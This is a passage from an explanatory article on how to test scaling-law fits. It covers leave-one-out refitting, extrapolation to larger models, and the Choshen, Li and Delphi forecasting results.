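Readers often cannot check for such problems. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 describe the curve fitting and 19 provide analysis code. Most report no meaningful test of the fitted law. When Li and colleagues fitted Kaplan's formula to several sets of runs, the fits consistently implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They suggest that missing details in Kaplan's paper may be partly responsible.

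### Leaving out one size at a time

A simple check is to remove each model in turn and refit the curve. For ScaleCNN, removing any of the six middle sizes leaves the exponent between 0.155 and 0.160. Removing the smallest lowers it to 0.134, and removing the largest raises it to 0.167. Both changes are much bigger than the variation of 0.002 across seeds because they reflect a bend in the data that repeating seeds can't reveal.

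The smallest and largest models affect the fitted exponent most, even when the power law is correct. In the Qwen 2.5 example, a 10% error at 72B changes the exponent by 0.013, while the same error at 7B changes it by 0.0004. Distilling only the smallest models, or training the largest one differently, would therefore distort the exponent much more than changing a model in the middle of the size range.

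Li and colleagues show that the choice of model sizes can change practical advice. They trained models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, then refitted the Chinchilla formula using only those up to about 100 million. The predicted best ratio of data to model size changed substantially. Using one learning rate for every size, instead of tuning it for each, also produced very different laws.

Removing models one at a time does not always identify a faulty one. Choshen and colleagues found that a single faulty model could cause large forecast errors, as the 2.8B Pythia model did. Testing the fit on models within the family did not detect the problem. The errors shrank as they added more models, which is another reason to measure more than the minimum number of sizes.

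### Predicting a larger model

The hardest check is to fit the curve to smaller models and predict a larger one. A plain power law fitted to the seven smaller ScaleCNN networks predicts an error rate of 22.3% for the largest. The measured rate is 24.7%, and the gap is about ten times the typical difference between seeds. The power law with a floor and the parabola both predict about 25%, which is much closer. This test can reject the plain power law, but it can't distinguish between the other two curves because the largest network is only 1.8 times the size of the next one.

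Extrapolating further tests the curve's shape better, but it also magnifies the effect of noise. Suppose the data follow a power law with 10% noise, and researchers fit a curve to predict a 270B model. Their typical miss would be about 25% if they had measured 2B, 9B and 27B, and about 15% if they had measured the seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B. A miss of this size is therefore not evidence against the power law, and a close prediction is only weak evidence for it unless simpler methods do worse. Wu and Wei made this comparison for probe error, and their law predicted better than assuming the next model would do no better than the last.

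For pretraining loss, the broadest evidence comes from Choshen and colleagues, who fitted more than 1,000 laws to data from 485 models. The assumption that a larger model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%. The best scaling laws typically had an error of about 4%, which is close to the variation between seeds. Their advice on what to train is fairly specific:

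| Question | Advice |
|---|---|
| How many models? | Five is "a safe bet", and they can be small; more make the forecast more robust |
| How large? | Sizes closer to the target usually help, but not always |
| Which checkpoints? | Include those from during training, but drop roughly the first 10 billion tokens |
| What if the budget is larger? | Train the target model itself for about 30% of its full run |

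In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest with an error below 10%. For Pythia, forecasts were reliable for a model 34 times larger. Dropping the earliest checkpoints could reduce the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. These results do not establish a single limit for extrapolation or show how best to space the model sizes.

This advice is harder to apply to behaviour. A training run produces many checkpoints, each with a loss, so five models can provide hundreds of points. Released families often include only the finished models, so a test of sycophancy or evaluation awareness gives one point per size. The recommendation of five models therefore applies to forecasting loss, not to establishing a power law in behaviour.

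A forecast is most convincing when researchers publish it before they train the larger model, because they can't adjust the formula to match the result. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page about one model in the open Delphi family, describes such a test. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the largest run, a 25B model trained on 600 billion tokens, and predicted that run's final loss to within 0.2%.

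That is a very good result for one model's loss, but it does not show that the data allowed only one forecast. The Delphi runs are among the four sets for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely different curves that fitted at least as well as the standard one. The two results do not conflict, because Mlodozeniec and Frei chose their own formula and extrapolated beyond the largest run. The Delphi forecast tested a complete procedure, including the choice of models, formula and fitting method, and a different procedure would need its own test.
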